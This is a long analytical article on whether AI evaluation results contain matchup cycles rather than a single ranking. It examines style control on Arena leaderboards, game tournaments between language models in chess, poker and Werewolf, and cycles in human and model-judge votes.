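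| System | Rank without style control | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

The adjusted ratings predict which model would win if the two answers had the same measured style. They have been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses the same four features. The style preferences they correct for seem fairly steady. The style coefficients in *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which Arena published under its former name, LMArena, changed little between April and July 2025.

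Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the search leaderboard went back to plain Bradley–Terry by default in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles. It added one term to correct for a preference for the left-hand answer, and another to correct for an advantage for systems from the same organisation as the earlier replies in the conversation. Other leaderboards choose other features. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, for example, adds loading time to length and formatting.

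Because the length feature is a ratio, even a uniform preference for longer answers leaves a small curl. For answers of 100, 300 and 900 tokens, the feature is 0.5 for the second against the first, 0.5 for the third against the second, and 0.8 for the third against the first, so the curl is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2. It can't create a cycle, because the longer answer always gains. If the ratio had a standard deviation of 0.3, LMSYS's coefficient would convert this curl to 0.17 logits, and detecting that in one triple would take about 3,400 votes per pair.

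### Does the adjustment remove real quality?

The obvious objection to style control is that longer answers are often better. LMSYS acknowledged this and gave the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate. Suppose an extra standard deviation of length adds 0.10 logits because voters like longer answers, and the better content that usually comes with it adds another 0.15. The regression includes length but not content quality, so it estimates a length coefficient of about 0.25. Style control then removes 43 Elo points from a system whose answers are one standard deviation longer than average, even though 26 of those points came from better content.

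Giving every system its own rating partly addresses this objection, because a general tendency for better systems to write more then doesn't inflate the coefficient. In effect, the regression compares a system's longer answers with its own shorter ones. But a system's longer answers may also be its better ones, in which case the objection still holds.

Liu (2026), in a personal blog post, tried to avoid this problem by comparing evenly matched systems, using about 98,000 Arena votes and 11 features of the text. Among systems whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other, style predicted the winner with a score of 0.585, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.53 for overall win rates. Liu concludes that style has predictive power independent of quality. This conclusion is too strong because two systems with equal averages can still differ in quality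 on a given prompt, where the longer answer may be the better one.

A better check is to compare the adjusted rankings with benchmarks outside the arena. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) did this in *What Wins a Vote?* for Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Their fullest model adjusts 127,092 votes on 116 systems for 13 features, including readability and variety of vocabulary. The adjustment moved 36 systems by at least ten ranks, and gpt-oss-120b fell by 48. If it removed bias without removing differences in capability, the new ranking should agree better with the benchmarks. The comparisons did not show that the new ranking measured capability any better. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side.

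They also found that the features overlap too much to single out any one as the cause. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of headers was associated with 22 per cent higher odds of winning when headers were the only feature in the model, but only 9 per cent higher odds once the other four formatting features were included. Variety of vocabulary had one of the most stable associations, at 17 per cent, but it is hard to classify as style or substance.

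### Four combinations

Whether a difference is additive and whether it concerns style are separate questions, so all four combinations can occur.

| | Additive | Not additive |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | One system is more accurate than another by the same margin in every subject | Each system is strongest on a different type of prompt, as in the earlier cycle from three prompt types |
| **Style** | All judges prefer longer answers | A judge looks at formatting when two answers are similar in length, and otherwise at length |

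The judge in the last cell can produce a cycle on its own while always applying the same rule. For example, it might pick the longer answer when the lengths differ by more than 150 tokens, and the answer with more bold text otherwise.

| System | Tokens | Bold phrases | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 300 | 12 | B, on bold text |
| **B** | 400 | 8 | C, on bold text |
| **C** | 500 | 4 | A, on length |

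Arena's figures on tone suggest that real tastes in style may not be additive either. Arena had a language model label the tone of each answer and published win rates for pairs of tones. Very positive answers beat negative ones 78 per cent of the time and neutral ones 64 per cent. If tastes were additive, these rates would imply that neutral answers beat negative ones 67 per cent of the time. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65 per cent of the time and neutral ones 54 per cent, which would imply 61 per cent for the same matchup, so an additive model can't fit all four win rates. Arena suggests that very negative answers do well on prompts like "Roast me", so the mismatch may come from mixing prompts. The figures also mix many systems, so they are only weak evidence.

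Judges who disagree can create a cycle even if each is consistent, just as a mix of prompts can. They may disagree about style, such as how much detail to give, or about substance, such as whether a system should have refused a request. In games, strategy can create cycles without a judge. A poker program's playing style may exploit one opponent and lose to another, but that style is part of its capability because the rules decide who wins.

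Non-transitive judgements also occur where presentation can hardly matter. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven language models which of two US cities has more people, and fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry rankings to each model's choices. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, two rankings with a combined weight of 41 per cent put Denver third of 50 cities, while the ranking with the most weight put it 41st. Strong stochastic transitivity failed in 13.8 per cent of the triples that included Denver, compared with 5.7 per cent overall. These failures need not be cycles, and the items were cities rather than AI systems, but the failures seem to reflect muddled knowledge of Denver rather than style.

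### Adding style to a model with a planar term

One can test whether style accounts for matchup structure by fitting ratings and a planar term, then adding measures of style and seeing how much the planar term shrinks. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for AI systems.

Plain differences in style have zero curl, so the model also needs interactions between features, and the form of those interactions matters. Let b be the amount of bold text in an answer and t its length.

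| Interaction | If i and j swap places | Curl |
|---|---|---|
| (b_i − b_j)(t_i − t_j) | Stays the same | Not a valid part of a win logit |
| b_i t_i − b_j t_j | Changes sign | Always zero |
| b_i t_j − t_i b_j | Changes sign | Can be non-zero |
| (b_i − b_j) × \|t_i − t_j\| | Changes sign | Can be non-zero |

The third interaction is a planar term with measured coordinates in place of latent ones. The fourth lets the weight on bold text depend on the gap in length, as it does for the judge above. Suppose length is measured in hundreds of tokens and bold text in groups of four phrases, and the weights are 1.5 on the bold difference and −1 on the fourth interaction. The win logits are then 0.5 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and −1 for A over C, which reproduces the judge's cycle.

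Zilinskas and colleagues tested ten interactions between formatting features, and none was significant after they corrected for multiple tests. However, they multiplied one difference by another, as in the first row, so the result provides no evidence for or against matchup structure.

The data for a proper test already exist. LMArena's release of 140,000 conversations from 2025 includes token and formatting counts for each battle. The 98,000 votes that Liu used cover 52 systems, or about 74 votes per pair, so a pure cycle among three systems would need win rates of about 59 per cent to be detectable. But an interaction's coefficient is estimated from all the votes, so an effect of about 0.02 logits per standard deviation would be detectable if the interaction overlapped little with the other terms.

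Adding useful predictors to a logistic model tends to enlarge its other coefficients, so the analyst should compare the planar term's share of the variance rather than its raw size. A smaller share would not prove that style was the cause, because systems that specialise in programming probably write more code blocks, and a count of code blocks could therefore absorb a real difference in capability.

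### Splitting the votes

Another approach is to refit the model within one topic, or to one judge's votes, and see whether the curl remains. The table shows what to expect from three possible sources of the curl. The last column refers to an experiment in which someone rewrites all the answers in a common style.

| Source of the curl | Within one topic | Within one judge | In a common style |
|---|---|---|---|
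| Systems with different strengths by topic | Disappears | Remains | Remains |
| Judges who disagree about style | Remains | Disappears | Disappears |
| One judge who applies different style criteria to different pairs | Remains | Remains | Disappears |

As with the rankings by language, small groups of votes are noisy, so the analyst should also refit the model to random groups of the same size. Splitting by judge is hardest on a public arena, where one person rarely votes often enough to reveal a cycle. It is easier when the judge is a language model, which can judge the same pairs as often as the analyst likes.

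Chawla and colleagues came closest to the within-judge test. They analysed each language model separately, with question wording and option order fixed, and still found significant violations of strong stochastic transitivity for every model and task. Disagreement between judges therefore cannot explain the violations, and neither can changes in wording or order. A single model may still switch between several consistent rankings, which is how they interpret the results.

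The earlier limit on cycles from mixed prompts, that the three win rates can't sum to more than 2, also applies if the Bradley–Terry rankings belong to different people, or to one judge's moods, instead of to types of prompt. The judge who switches between bold text and length can exceed that limit, since following the rule three times in four would give a sum of 2.25.

### Rewriting the answers

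The most direct test would have a human or machine editor rewrite every answer to the same length and format while keeping its content, then have the same judges compare the same pairs again. If the planar term disappears, style was probably its source. Rewriting can also correct mistakes or drop useful detail, so the experiment needs a control in which the editor rewrites each answer in its original style. It would be better still to assign styles at random, which would break the link between style and quality that complicates style control. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

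No published study seems to have used rewriting to measure matchup structure among AI systems, though several have used related methods. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave judges deliberately flawed answers to expose their biases. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead had Claude Opus 4.6 produce legal work at three intended levels of quality. Practising attorneys' choices between pairs closely matched the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. One system wrote everything, so the study can't show matchup effects between systems.

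*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) adjusts for length without rewriting the answers, and shows that whether length explains a preference can depend on the pair of models. Qwen3-Next-80B wrote more than the larger Qwen3-235B, but three model judges all preferred it both before and after two kinds of length adjustment. Claude Opus 4.5's answers were 43 per cent shorter than Qwen3-235B's, and in that matchup the winner after adjustment depended on the judge and the method.

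## How much non-transitive structure appears when AI systems play games against each other?

When no judge is involved, the amount of non-transitive structure depends on the game. Published results show matchup effects among Go programs and in poker, while language models playing chess or the group game Werewolf fall into a clear order.

### Eight Go programs

The earliest test on strong AI systems used the eight Go programs mentioned earlier. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted the programs' win rates first with Elo ratings and then with ratings plus one planar term. The total error (the square root of the summed squared errors over the whole table) was 0.85 for Elo and 0.35 with the planar term. Across the table's 56 entries, the typical error was about 11 percentage points for Elo and 5 with the planar term.

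Three of the eight programs formed a cycle. Two were versions of AlphaGo, one using a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other using a policy network, which suggests moves. The third was Zen, the only one of the eight that was not a version of AlphaGo.

| Matchup | Observed win rate | Elo | Elo plus a planar term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network against policy network | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
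| Policy network against Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Zen against value network | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three matchups, and adding the planar term corrected both. The three observed win rates add up to 2.3, but a mix of consistent rankings can produce a total of at most 2. If these rates are accurate, explaining the cycle requires effects specific to particular pairs of programs.

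However, this measures fit rather than prediction, because no results were held out. Eight programs have only 28 pairwise win rates, and ratings with a planar term use 18 free parameters to fit them. Even if the ratings had missed only noise, the best planar term would have removed about two thirds of the squared error. It removed 83 per cent, which is better but not by a wide margin.

### Predicting matchups that the model has not seen

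Bertrand and colleagues ran a harder test by hiding 20 per cent of the matchups in tables of results between computer players in many games, then predicting them from the rest. Their planar terms improved on Elo most in games that experts already considered cyclic, such as Blotto, in which players divide troops between battlefields, and Kuhn poker, a simplified version with three cards. On two tables of pure noise, extra parameters made the predictions worse. They also failed to help in Connect Four and a small version of the board game Quoridor, and Bertrand and colleagues could not explain why.

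In their tables for Go and for AlphaStar, the *StarCraft II* program, the largest planar term was a ranking. Cycles are still possible, because smaller terms can reverse close matchups. Vadori and Savani found 12 of 20 AlphaStar players in a single cycle.

Results from human players give a sense of scale. Lee and Chen compared their low-rank model with Bradley–Terry on professional *StarCraft II* and men's tennis, holding out 30 per cent of the matches.

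| | Players | Pairs that had met | Bradley–Terry accuracy | Low-rank model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *StarCraft II*, 2010–2016 | 1,958 | 1.9% | 0.713 | 0.766 |
| Tennis, 2000–2018 | 723 | 6.4% | 0.658 | 0.652 |

In *StarCraft II*, the richer model made nearly a fifth fewer wrong predictions. In tennis it did slightly worse, as one would expect if there was little matchup structure. Lee and Chen suggest that *StarCraft II* offers a wide choice of units and strategies, while opponents would soon discover an obvious weakness in a tennis professional. Some of the gain in *StarCraft II* may come from pairs that met in both the training and the test matches, since the test held out individual matches rather than whole pairs.

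Their finding that 70 per cent of *StarCraft II* triples violate stochastic transitivity is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a table of independent random win logits would violate it in 75 per cent of triples. Over 98 per cent of the pairs had never met, so nearly all of those triples depend on the model's predictions for unplayed matches. Bertrand and colleagues looked only at pairs with many games. In human chess, the largest planar term gave a clear ranking once every pair had more than 80 games. In *StarCraft II*, the ranking was less clear even with more than 200 games per pair.

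### Chess between language models

The largest study of language models is *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026). It reports full round robins in chess, poker and Werewolf among leading models as of February 2026, played on Kaggle Game Arena, a platform run by Google's data-science site Kaggle. Every pair played equally often in chess and poker, so uneven schedules do not distort those rankings as they do others.

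In chess, each pair of the 11 models played 40 games, with each model playing White in half of them. The models had to work out which moves were legal themselves, and a model lost the game after four failed attempts at a move. These are the Bradley–Terry ratings in Elo points, with the lowest set to zero. In the second version, each game began from one of 20 popular openings, because the models all favoured the Sicilian Defence when the opening wasn't set for them.

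| Model | Standard start | Varied openings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | 1253 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | 1263 |
| o3 | 1009 | 934 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 889 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 739 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | 635 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | 484 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 252 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 228 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | 102 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 0 |

Only the top two changed places, and they were nearly level in both versions. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on one favourite opening. The gaps between tiers are also so wide that only a very large matchup effect could reverse them. Gemini 3 Flash leads o3 by 288 points, so o3 would need a matchup advantage of more than 1.66 logits to be favoured to win.

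The order may be so clear partly because much of the skill being tested depends little on the opponent. A model that loses track of the board will lose to almost any opponent that can keep track of it. Weaker models proposed more illegal moves as the game went on, and DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five retries a game and often more than ten.

Forty games are too few to rule out a cycle within a tier. According to the earlier power calculation, a cycle among three evenly matched models can be reliably detected only if each model beats the next about 62 per cent of the time. The three Claude models are within 114 points of one another, and a weaker cycle among them could easily go unnoticed.

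### Werewolf and its equilibrium ratings

In Werewolf, two of the eight players are secretly werewolves. The other six, the village, try to identify them and vote them out. One villager, the Seer, can learn another player's role each night, and the Doctor can protect someone from attack. The eight models in this part of the study played 31,472 games.

Win rates alone would be misleading because the two sides are not equally strong. When Gemini 3 Pro controlled all eight players, the village won 73 per cent of games under the standard rules and 57 per cent after the designers had adjusted them. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore rate the models with an imaginary game between three players:

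1. One player picks a role, and the other two each pick a model.
2. The first model-picker scores its model's win rate in that role minus the other model's. The second scores the reverse.
3. The role-picker scores the size of that difference, whichever model is ahead, and so prefers roles that separate the models.

Before solving the game, the method shrinks differences that could easily be noise. It then finds a correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over combinations of a role and two models such that no player would gain by departing from the choice drawn for them. It chooses the distribution with the highest entropy among those that meet this condition. A model's equilibrium rating is its average advantage across the opponents and roles drawn from this distribution.

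Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rating, 0.10 per cent, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at −0.36. GPT-5 mini was last at −6.78. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did badly in the Seer role, perhaps because they couldn't share what they had learned without attracting suspicion.

These ratings can't reveal cycles among the models' styles of play, though. Nash averaging, described earlier, uses the results between each pair of systems, but the Werewolf method starts from each model's win rate in each role, averaged over everyone it played with and against. Those averages don't show who beat whom, and within any one role the model with the higher win rate always ranks higher.

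A separate analysis does use that record. It follows the voting framework of Lanctot and colleagues, counting a vote for model A over model B whenever A scores higher than B in the same game. An arrow runs from A to B if more votes favor A over B than B over A. The resulting graph has no cycle. Gemini 3 Pro is ahead of all seven other models, Gemini 3 Flash is ahead of six, and so on down to GPT-5 mini, which is behind all seven. The equilibrium ratings give the same order.

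The absence of a cycle is only weak evidence against matchup effects, because each game has eight players. Any advantage one model has over another is diluted by the six other players, and the Elo ratings for the whole pool span just 151 points. The models have a consistent order in eight-player games, but that order may not hold when only two of them play.

### Cycles from too few games

The Werewolf data also show how easily small samples produce cycles. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples from the games, with replacement, and counted the cycles in each. Samples as large as the full data set contained an average of 0.047 cycles, compared with 2.048 in samples of 1,000 games. The full results contain no cycles, so sampling error probably caused these.

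In *Who is a Better Player*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) report many loops among 20 language models playing five board games. They found an average of 93 loops each in Gomoku (five in a row) and a game whose rules the models negotiated, 79 each in Reversi and noughts and crosses, and 8 in chess. They take the loops as a sign that the models' play is unstable.

But neither the high counts nor the low one in chess is good evidence about the underlying win probabilities, because each pair played only one game in each of the three tournaments. Twenty players form 1,140 triples. If a coin flip had decided every game, a quarter of those triples, or 285, would have formed a cycle in a single tournament on average. The low count in chess may mean that skill matters more there, or that chess had more draws, which can't be part of a cycle.

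### Poker: how often a model wins and how much

Poker gave the most interesting results. Ten models played two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, with 20,000 hands per pair and 900,000 in total. To reduce the role of luck, each pair played every sequence of 100 hands twice, swapping seats and cards the second time. The models could see all the earlier hands in the sequence, including the opponent's cards, so they could adapt to each other. This makes matchup effects more likely than in a game where every hand starts afresh.

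The leaderboard ranks models by average winnings, measured in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands. GPT-5.2 came first with 46.6, and GPT-5 mini came last by a long way with −94.9. Yet GPT-5 mini won 65 per cent of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro and 55 per cent against Gemini 3 Flash. Grok 4 was third in winnings with 27.1, but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents.

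These results are possible because margins of victory vary. Suppose X wins six out of ten matches by 20 big blinds each and loses the other four by 50 each. X has won 60 per cent of the matches but is down 80 big blinds overall. How often a model wins and how much it wins therefore give two different tables of results, each with its own ratings and matchup component.

The table of winnings is skew-symmetric, like a table of win logits, because one player's gain is the other's loss. The leaderboard ranks models by their row averages in this table. Apart from a factor of 10/9, these averages are the additive effects in the Hodge decomposition, so the leaderboard leaves out the matchup component. The leaderboard also depends heavily on which models are in the pool. The nine models other than GPT-5 mini averaged a profit of 10.5, all of which came from GPT-5 mini. Grok 4's profits over its nine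 matchups add up to 244, while GPT-5 mini's losses add up to 854. If Grok 4 won even 29 per cent of the money GPT-5 mini lost, it at best broke even against the other eight models combined.

Grok 4's style of play fits this pattern. When its opponent raised first, it re-raised 57 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for GPT-5.2, the next most aggressive model. Re-raising makes pots bigger. Grok 4 also has the widest confidence interval on the leaderboard, from 15 to 39, as expected for a model with unusually large wins and losses.

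For GPT-5 mini's wins over the Gemini models, the published betting statistics suggest an explanation. In two-player poker, the player on the "button" acts first and can raise at once. If the opponent folds, the raiser wins the big blind. GPT-5 mini raised on 98 per cent of these hands, and Gemini 3 Pro folded to such raises more often than any other model. Let s_i be how often model i raises from the button and f_i how often it folds to such a raise. Each player has the button for half of the hands, so i's net gain from folds, in big blinds per 100 hands, is about

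50 (s_i f_j − f_i s_j).

This is a planar term with measured coordinates. The table applies it to GPT-5 mini, which folds to 21 per cent of such raises.

| Opponent | Raises from the button | Folds to a raise | GPT-5 mini's net gain from folds | Who won more matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 44% | +16.0 | GPT-5 mini (65%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 34% | +9.3 | GPT-5 mini (55%) |
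| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 24% | +3.6 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 84% | 23% | +2.8 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88% | 23% | +2.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| o3 | 87% | 22% | +1.7 | o3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 14% | −2.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Grok 4 | 95% | 13% | −3.7 | Grok 4 (90%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 8% | −5.8 | GPT-5.2 |

The two opponents that GPT-5 mini beat are the two from which it should have gained most in this way. The calculation assumes that each model played against GPT-5 mini as it played against everyone else, and two successes out of nine can't prove the explanation. But plausibly, GPT-5 mini played large pots badly and the Gemini models rarely made it play one because they folded so often.

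Folding doesn't produce a cycle by itself. All the raising and folding rates are positive, so the points lie on one side of the origin and the term is a ranking, with GPT-5 mini fourth. A cycle would require combining this ranking with a different one for play in larger pots, where GPT-5 mini is presumably last.

### Is there a cycle in the poker results?

GPT-5 mini beat both Gemini models and lost to the other seven models, so there is a cycle if either Gemini model beat one of those seven. Neither beat GPT-5.2 or o3, because GPT-5.2 beat everyone and o3 lost only to GPT-5.2. That leaves Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2 and the two Claude models. *Game Arena* does not give the Gemini models' win rates against these five in its text, so the complete table of win rates or the released hand records would be needed to settle whether a cycle exists.

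Without a cycle, some of the results would have to be odd. Gemini 3 Flash made a profit overall, but it could have had a winning record only against Gemini 3 Pro, if against anyone. Ignoring ties, Grok 4's three winning records would have to be against GPT-5 mini and the two Gemini models. But GPT-5 mini's 55 per cent against Gemini 3 Flash may be chance. If a match is one sequence of 100 hands, each pair played 200 matches, and the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. The 65 per cent against Gemini 3 Pro is much less likely to be chance, but it need not be part of a cycle, because Gemini 3 Pro lost money overall and could well have lost to all five opponents.

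The evidence against additivity is stronger. Grok 4 beat GPT-5 mini in 90 per cent of matches, and GPT-5 mini beat Gemini 3 Pro in 65 per cent. If win logits were additive, Grok 4 would have beaten Gemini 3 Pro in 94 per cent. But no model in the tournament won more than 90 per cent of its matches against any opponent, so the curl for these three models must be at least 0.62. With 200 matches per pair, that minimum is only about 1.7 standard errors from zero. The curl is probably much larger, given how few opponents Grok 4 beat. If Grok 4 won 60 per cent of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro, the curl would be 2.4, which is more than seven standard errors from zero.

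The stronger models show little sign of matchup structure. The text gives all six pairwise win rates for GPT-5.2, o3, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| | GPT-5.2 | o3 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | – | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| **o3** | 42% | – | 52% | 50% |
| **Opus 4.5** | 42% | 48% | – | 59% |
| **Sonnet 4.5** | 40% | 50% | 41% | – |

The largest curl, 0.44, is for o3, Opus and Sonnet. These three nearly form a cycle because o3 beats Opus, Opus beats Sonnet, and Sonnet ties with o3. With 200 matches per pair, though, the standard error of that curl is about 0.24. A chi-square test of all four models gives 3.6 on three degrees of freedom, close to the average of 3 expected from chance alone.

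### Different games, different rankings

Matchup effects within each game are small compared with the differences between games. Gemini 3 Pro came first in chess and Werewolf but eighth of ten in poker. The rank correlation between chess and poker is only 0.16 across the ten models that played both. Across the eight that also played Werewolf, rankings in Werewolf have a correlation of 0.62 with those in chess and 0.21 with those in poker.

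The number of players at a poker table may also affect how models rank. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* seats language models at tables of ten. GPT-5.2 came first there too, but only marginally ahead of Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, which were sixth and ninth in the two-player tournament. Folding often costs less at a table of ten because each player posts the forced bets less often, so the cautious style that hurts a model against one opponent may do little harm against nine.

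*SocialGym* (2026) measures this kind of specialisation among ten mostly smaller models in 18 games of negotiation, deception and strategy. The ratings over all 18 games separate 38 of the 45 pairs with 95 per cent confidence. Ratings from the simple matrix games alone separate 26 pairs, five of them in the opposite order to the overall ratings. Gemma3-4B ranks second in those games, while the larger Gemma3-12B ranks last, 166 points behind. The six highest-rated models all do better in games with hidden roles than in games where everyone has complete information, and the four smallest all do worse.

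Each of these separate rankings is additive by construction, so none contains a cycle. Results pooled over several games could still contain one, as could results pooled over different types of prompt.

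## How much appears when people or models judge AI answers?

When people or models vote on chatbots' answers, ratings explain most of the pattern of wins, and the cycles reported among systems are small enough to be due to chance. Language models acting as judges produce cycles among answers to a single prompt, but these rarely result in a cycle among systems.

### Cycles in human votes

Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, propose a cheap way to find the best system in a pool. The method works only if one system beats all the others, so they checked seven sets of human votes for this and for stricter conditions. All seven had such a winner, but none satisfied strong stochastic transitivity, and four violated even the weak form.

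One of the four is an early release of Chatbot Arena votes, which covers 33,000 conversations according to *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026). In these votes, RWKV-4-Raven-14B usually beats ChatGLM-6B, and ChatGLM-6B usually beats GPT4All-13B-Snoozy, but RWKV doesn't usually beat GPT4All. All three are small open models from 2023, far weaker than current systems, so the example is weak evidence about today's leaderboards.

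The small number of votes per pair is a bigger problem. Gharat and colleagues kept a group of systems in which every pair had met at least once, so a single vote could determine which system counted as the usual winner. If 33,000 votes were spread evenly across all pairs of 20 systems, each pair would have about 174, including ties. With 174 votes per pair, a pure cycle among three systems can be reliably detected only if each beats the next at least about 56 per cent of the time.

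In the newer Arena data, the search systems and five text systems, including Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek R1, pass the weak test. The vision systems fail it because Gemini 2.0 Flash beats Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beats Gemini 2.0 Flash. The text-to-image systems also fail. Gharat and colleagues suggest that judgements of images are more subjective. Pool size may also matter, since the eight image systems form 56 triples and the five text systems form only 10.

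A failed test can mean little, as the text-to-image table shows. In its cycle, B beats D in 52 per cent of votes, D beats C in 52 per cent, and C beats B in 51 per cent. The curl is 0.20, which would take about 2,350 votes per pair to detect reliably. Every pairing among B, C, D and a fourth system, E, is within two points of an even match. Among equally good systems, a quarter of triples form an observed cycle by chance, however many votes they get. Four equal systems form four triples, so chance would produce one cycle on average.

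Splitting the whole table into ratings and matchups gives a better idea of the size of the effect. The row averages of the win logits account for 98.7 per cent of the variation among the eight systems. The remainder has a standard deviation of about 0.06 logits, or 11 Elo points, which is what sampling error alone would produce if each pair had about 1,000 votes. A single rating per system describes the table almost perfectly, even though the table violates every form of stochastic transitivity that Gharat and colleagues tested.

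Strong stochastic transitivity is especially easy to violate by chance. System A beats D 63 per cent of the time and D beats C 52 per cent of the time, but A beats C only 60 per cent of the time, three points short of the 63 per cent that the strong form requires. When two systems are nearly equal, as C and D are, sampling error can determine which one looks easier to beat.

### Removing a handful of votes

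Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked system. Because trying every possible set would take far too long, their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two ratings, removes the most influential votes, and refits the Bradley–Terry model to confirm that the order has changed. The changes it finds are therefore real, but a smaller set may exist.

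| Results | Removals that change the leader | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, model judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena, human votes | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena, human votes | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
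| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, the two votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing them moved GPT-4-1106-preview above GPT-4-0125-preview. Upsets move ratings the most, but removing one such loss from a system with 5,000 votes still raises its rating by only about 0.15 Elo points, so the two versions of GPT-4 must have had nearly equal ratings.

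For this reason, the result is less alarming than it sounds. Basketball, where careless voting can't be the cause, is also near the top of the table. Huang, Shen and colleagues credit MT-Bench's more robust ranking to its expert judges and carefully chosen questions, but MT-Bench also covers only six systems, and they find that sensitivity depends on the gaps between ratings. The test also searches for the most damaging votes, so it is much harsher than ordinary sampling error.

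Small cycles are fragile in the same way. A cycle disappears if any of its three pairs changes winner, so it is only as secure as its closest pair. Suppose C's 51 per cent against B in the text-to-image data came from 1,000 votes, 510 to 490. Removing 21 of C's wins would put B ahead and end the cycle. Even if every vote is sound, a margin of 20 votes in 1,000 could easily be due to chance. Estimating curls also takes far more votes than estimating ratings, so an arena with too few votes to show which of its top two systems has the higher rating is very unlikely to have enough to establish a cycle of similar size.

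### Cycles among answers to one prompt

Contradictions are easier to study with a model judge, because it can compare the same answers as often as an analyst likes. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which a model judge compares each system's answers with those of one fixed baseline. They had GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo compare existing answers from 20 systems with each other.

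The procedure for each prompt had three steps:

1. The judge read two answers and gave a probability that each was better. It did this twice in each order, and Xu and colleagues averaged the four results to reduce position bias, the habit of favouring an answer because of where it appears.
2. An average above 0.525 counted as a win, one below 0.475 as a loss, and anything between as a tie.
3. With three systems there are 27 possible patterns of wins, losses and ties, of which 14 are inconsistent with any ranking. The measure of non-transitivity is the share of prompts with one of those 14.

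Only two of the 14 patterns are cycles. The others involve ties, such as A tying with B and B tying with C while A beats C. That is only a mild contradiction, since two small differences can add up to a noticeable one. Xu and colleagues also ran the analysis without the band for ties, and nearly all the remaining contradictions are cycles. The table gives both versions as percentages of prompts.

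| Three systems compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 3.98 | 0.25 | 21.37 | 1.12 |
| One well ahead of two similar systems | 5.96 | 1.24 | 22.48 | 0.25 |
| Two similar systems well ahead of one | 3.98 | 0.99 | 22.86 | 1.86 |
| All similar | 8.45 | 2.86 | 20.87 | 1.99 |

A judge that picked winners at random would produce cycles on 25 per cent of prompts, so both judges are far more consistent than chance. GPT-4-Turbo's cycles are most common among similar systems, as expected if they come from close calls. GPT-3.5-Turbo's high figures come almost entirely from ties. It often picked the answer in a particular position, so averaging over the two orders left many of its scores near 0.5.

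Position bias also accounts for most of GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions. For the three similar systems, GPT-4-Turbo favoured the same answer in both orders for all three pairs on 217 of the 805 prompts. One of those 217 prompts had a non-transitive pattern, compared with 67 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge's reasoning is a second cause, since some contradictions remain without position bias, but one prompt is weak evidence for that. The answers to the 217 prompts may also have differed more clearly in quality, which would itself make contradictions rarer.

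Asking the judge to reason before deciding made its choices less dependent on order, raising the number of fully consistent prompts from 217 to 301, but it also roughly doubled the number of cycles, from 23 to 47. Giving the judge a checklist of criteria made almost no difference.

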